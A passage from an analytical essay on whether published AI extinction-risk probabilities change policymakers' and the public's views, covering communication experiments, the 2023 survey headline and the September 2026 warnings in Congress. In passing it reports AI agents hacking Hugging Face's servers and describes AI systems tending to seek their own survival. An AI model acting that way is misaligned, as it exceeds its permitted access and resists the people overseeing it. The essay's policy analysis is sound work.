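Disagreement seems to make officials wait. In the War College experiment on analysts' confidence, disagreement made them more inclined to delay even when further study was unlikely to help. The public may react similarly. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2014 that, in a survey experiment, even modest dissent among scientists lowered Americans' support for environmental policies.

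A study of climate policymakers is more encouraging. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, about half of them active negotiators. The policymakers first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100. They then saw the forecasts of 30 climate models for one path of future emissions and gave their probabilities again. A third of the policymakers, chosen at random, saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the models. Another third also saw the few models outside that range, and the rest saw a dot for every model.

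Most policymakers moved towards the forecasts, but not far. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers. On a standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, the revised answers were 0.21 from the policymakers' original answers and 0.32 from the forecasts. The negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did, perhaps because their original answers reflected their countries' positions.

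Showing every model made policymakers roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move their answers closer to the forecasts, depending on the analysis. They also found this version no less credible, rating it 4.8 out of 7 compared with 4.6 for the bare range. But the improvement in answers was not statistically significant on other measures, such as overall distance from the forecasts, and it did not appear among business students who took the same test.

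This suggests that experts can show their disagreement without losing credibility if their forecasts are comparable and presented together. All 30 models forecast the same quantity for the same emissions, and policymakers saw them on one chart from a source they knew. Politicians usually hear p(doom) figures one at a time, from people who define "doom" differently and have different time frames in mind. The nearest equivalent to the climate chart would be a plot of every answer that one of the forecasting panels gave to a single question.

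The Paris study also gives some support to the view that probabilities matter less than forecasters hope. At the conference where governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, the typical policymaker gave only an 8% chance of meeting it.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An official who publishes a wide range may worry that people will stop believing the figure or the office that issued it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or past global warming. Each person saw either a single number, a number with a range, or a number with a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, out of 7, was 4.52 with no stated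 uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

The pattern held when the researchers combined their four online experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| How the uncertainty was stated | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

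The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the unemployment rate made no measurable difference to 1,531 readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians. People's views on immigration also did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, so the finding isn't limited to uncontroversial subjects.

If this carries over to AI, a forecaster loses less trust by saying "3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%" than by saying "3%, but this is very uncertain". But van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, which statisticians can in principle measure. In each case a single source reported its own uncertainty, and rival experts who contradict one another may damage trust more. The ranges in the study were also much narrower than the gap in AI forecasts. One of the widest,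 for a fall in unemployment, ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13, while the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 167.

### Testing messages about AI itself

Researchers have begun to test AI warnings directly, though mostly on the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that few surveys about AI cover political elites, the people the estimates are supposed to persuade.

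Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

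Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have no obvious motive to play down the extinction message. But they compared themes, so the weak result for extinction doesn't show whether adding a percentage weakens or strengthens the message. A message that fails to stir the public may still persuade a legislator.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Shendruk calls it an "existential distraction", and Harford worries that it draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim about AI's present harms in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. People who read dramatic warnings remained just as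 alert to current problems, and the University of Zurich calls this the first systematic evidence on the question. The finding answers Shendruk better than Harford, since it concerns AI's present harms, not other disasters. The experiments also did not test whether extinction warnings take up a legislature's limited time.

### The headline of 2023

The best-known AI risk figure of 2023 was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited it that March in a New York Times essay, where they wrote that more than 700 researchers had been surveyed. The claim then spread through talks, news reports and television interviews.

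It came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but far fewer than 700 people had answered the question behind it:

- AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 researchers.
- 738 of them replied.
- 162 of those answered the question about extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by a failure to control advanced AI.
- Their median answer was 10%, so about 81 people gave 10% or more. That is about 2% of the researchers contacted.

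The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the claim back to these 162 people within weeks. The low response rate is a more serious problem than the small number of answers. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, and with 162 answers the margin of error on "half" is only about eight percentage points either way. The claim also relied on the more alarming of the survey's two questions. The median answer to the other was 5%, so a sceptic could have said that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

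A larger survey later gave the headline some support. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. The headline was therefore a fair description of the people who answered, but it overstated how many people that was and did not mention disempowerment. Anyone who repeated it to a legislator risked having to explain these flaws to a well-informed critic.

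### A statement without a number

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

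The statement was probably easier to sign because it gave no number. Shendruk lists a p(doom) of above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and above 0% for OpenAI's Sam Altman. All three signed. An estimate of 10% would have been too low for Hendrycks and perhaps too high for Altman.

The sentence spread at least as widely as the survey headline, and it got politicians' attention without giving a probability. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and governments used similar language at Bletchley Park in November. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for the risk, although they find little evidence that it increased public interest in regulation.

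A high probability was not enough to produce a policy either. Lina Khan gave her optimistic 15% in late 2023, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. The agency kept working on fraud and competition rather than making extinction its main concern. Those are its legal duties, and Khan had no power to regulate a threat to human survival.

### September 2026

The US government and the AI companies were already worried before the next wave of warnings came. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline in June 2026, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). In July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in AI capability. AI agents also hacked Hugging Face's servers that summer, which led OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules.

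On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up shares in the company, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen within a few years, but gave no probability.

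Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Among the Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks", according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026).

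The people who controlled the agenda were less alarmed. President Trump said on the Thursday that he had no such concerns. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of a broader AI bill.

A senior Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would spare their staff from studying the subject.

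Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0%. Hubinger's 10% had a later deadline, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to about 4% by the end of 2030, and someone who expects the danger only after 2030 could agree with both men. Few readers would notice the different deadlines. Shendruk, who criticised p(doom) figures for their lack of rigour, attached the 2030 deadline to Hubinger's 10%, which more than doubles the yearly risk Hubinger had implied.

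On 21 September members of the UN's scientific panel on AI spoke in New York, where a journalist asked them about Coxon. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, complained that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio, her co-chair, distinguished the risks scientists know about from those they can only extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. He asked for a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

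On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company can hire an auditor whether its chief executive puts the risk at 25% or 0%, much as people with very different estimates could sign the 2023 statement.

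Congress moved more slowly. By 4 December it had passed none of the three major bills on advanced AI that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Was it the figure that won attention?

Hubinger's percentage was easy to quote and appeared in much of the coverage. But similar figures had been public for years, and comparing the main warnings suggests that the number did not set off the reaction.

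| Warning | Probability | Deadline | Who gave it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | None | None | Hundreds of scientists and executives | Political leaders repeated it |
| Hinton on CNN, August 2026 | 10% to 20% | None reported | A Nobel laureate outside the industry | Nothing comparable to September |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | 2030 | A researcher who had just resigned | Calls for action in Congress |
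| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | 2036 | A senior researcher still at Anthropic | Wide coverage alongside Coxon |

Hinton's figure was at least as high as Hubinger's and came only four weeks earlier. Coxon caused the greater stir without giving a probability, and Solender credits Coxon's post with starting the frenzy. Coxon had also made a personal sacrifice by speaking, which made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing, whereas Hubinger was describing his own employer's work. Shendruk argues that people who give such numbers rely on their reputations and ask the public to trust "the source, not the method". This criticism is also a good explanation of why the same 10% can attract much more attention when one person gives it than when another does.

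The Hugging Face hack is a strong rival explanation. Harford suggests it as one reason Hubinger's post "hit such a nerve", and Reuters mentioned cases of AI agents hacking outside systems when it explained the alarm. A politician who doubted every forecast could still see that AI agents had broken into a company's servers. Asteroid funding similarly came after a visible event.

The companies' own calls for a slowdown also matter, because legislators take less of a risk in supporting a rule when the firms it would restrict ask governments to coordinate one. Representative Greg Landsman told Solender that everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation. That argument doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. But the companies had asked in July, and most of the calls in Congress came after 8 September, so neither the hack nor the industry's position can explain the timing by itself.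 Most plausibly, the summer's events made politicians receptive and Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion to speak. Reporters then had a short figure to print from Hubinger.

This is only a judgement about one week. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts appeared almost together, so nobody can observe how Congress would have reacted to the first without the second.

### Did the spread give opponents a reason to wait?

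The divergent estimates could easily have hurt the case for acting on AI risk. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming, when climate scientists agreed far more than AI researchers do now.

In September 2026, however, opponents of new rules mostly gave other reasons. Scribner lists the main obstacles as competition with China, the fear that a company that pauses alone will fall behind, and disagreement in Washington over how far regulation should go. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who wanted a cautious approach, wrote that "we need AI to flourish". A narrower range of estimates would not have removed any of these objections, since a government that fears losing a race to China may still fear it even if everyone agreed that the risk of catastrophe was 5%.

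The anonymous Democrat's remark is the most direct evidence that predictions did harm, but it is one person's opinion, and that person still supported the committee. The lawmaker was talking about Coxon, who had given a deadline but no probability, and objected to an extreme prediction rather than to disagreement between experts. At most, the remark shows that a frightening forecast can make some influential people unwilling to listen to its author.

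The spread in estimates may have done more damage than is visible, because officials who decide that the experts don't know what they are talking about don't have to say so. Politicians may also cite China as their reason for not acting because it sounds better than admitting that they don't believe the scientists.

Quoting only the percentages also hides some agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. In both camps combined, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many who accept that weak statement would oppose a ban on larger models, but it would tell a legislator who wants to fund safety research more than the fact that the experts' estimates run from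 0% to 99%. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Some of the spread may therefore come from experts who have never encountered the arguments they are rating.

### Perhaps the numbers changed little

The commitments governments have obtained fit this view best. Auditors, safety teams and early access to new models are useful over a very wide range of probabilities, so governments could ask for them without agreeing on a figure. The Paris policymakers mostly kept their original beliefs when they saw new forecasts, and there is little reason to expect politicians who hear a percentage on television to change theirs more.

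The argument is weaker for costly measures. Nobody has tried to pass a worldwide limit on AI training, so we can't tell from past experience how the disagreement would affect one. Sanders's proposed pause would be a better test, because its opponents would have good reason to ask which estimate justified it.

Researchers could also test the effect of the numbers directly. They could give each congressional staffer one of three versions of the same warning: one with no figure, one with a single estimate of 10%, or one with the full spread of expert answers. Each person would rate their support for a particular bill and for waiting. If the answers varied about as much as they did in the hostage experiment, the researchers would need about 500 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Congress has only 535 members, but it employs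 thousands of staff, who write most of the briefings in which such numbers appear.
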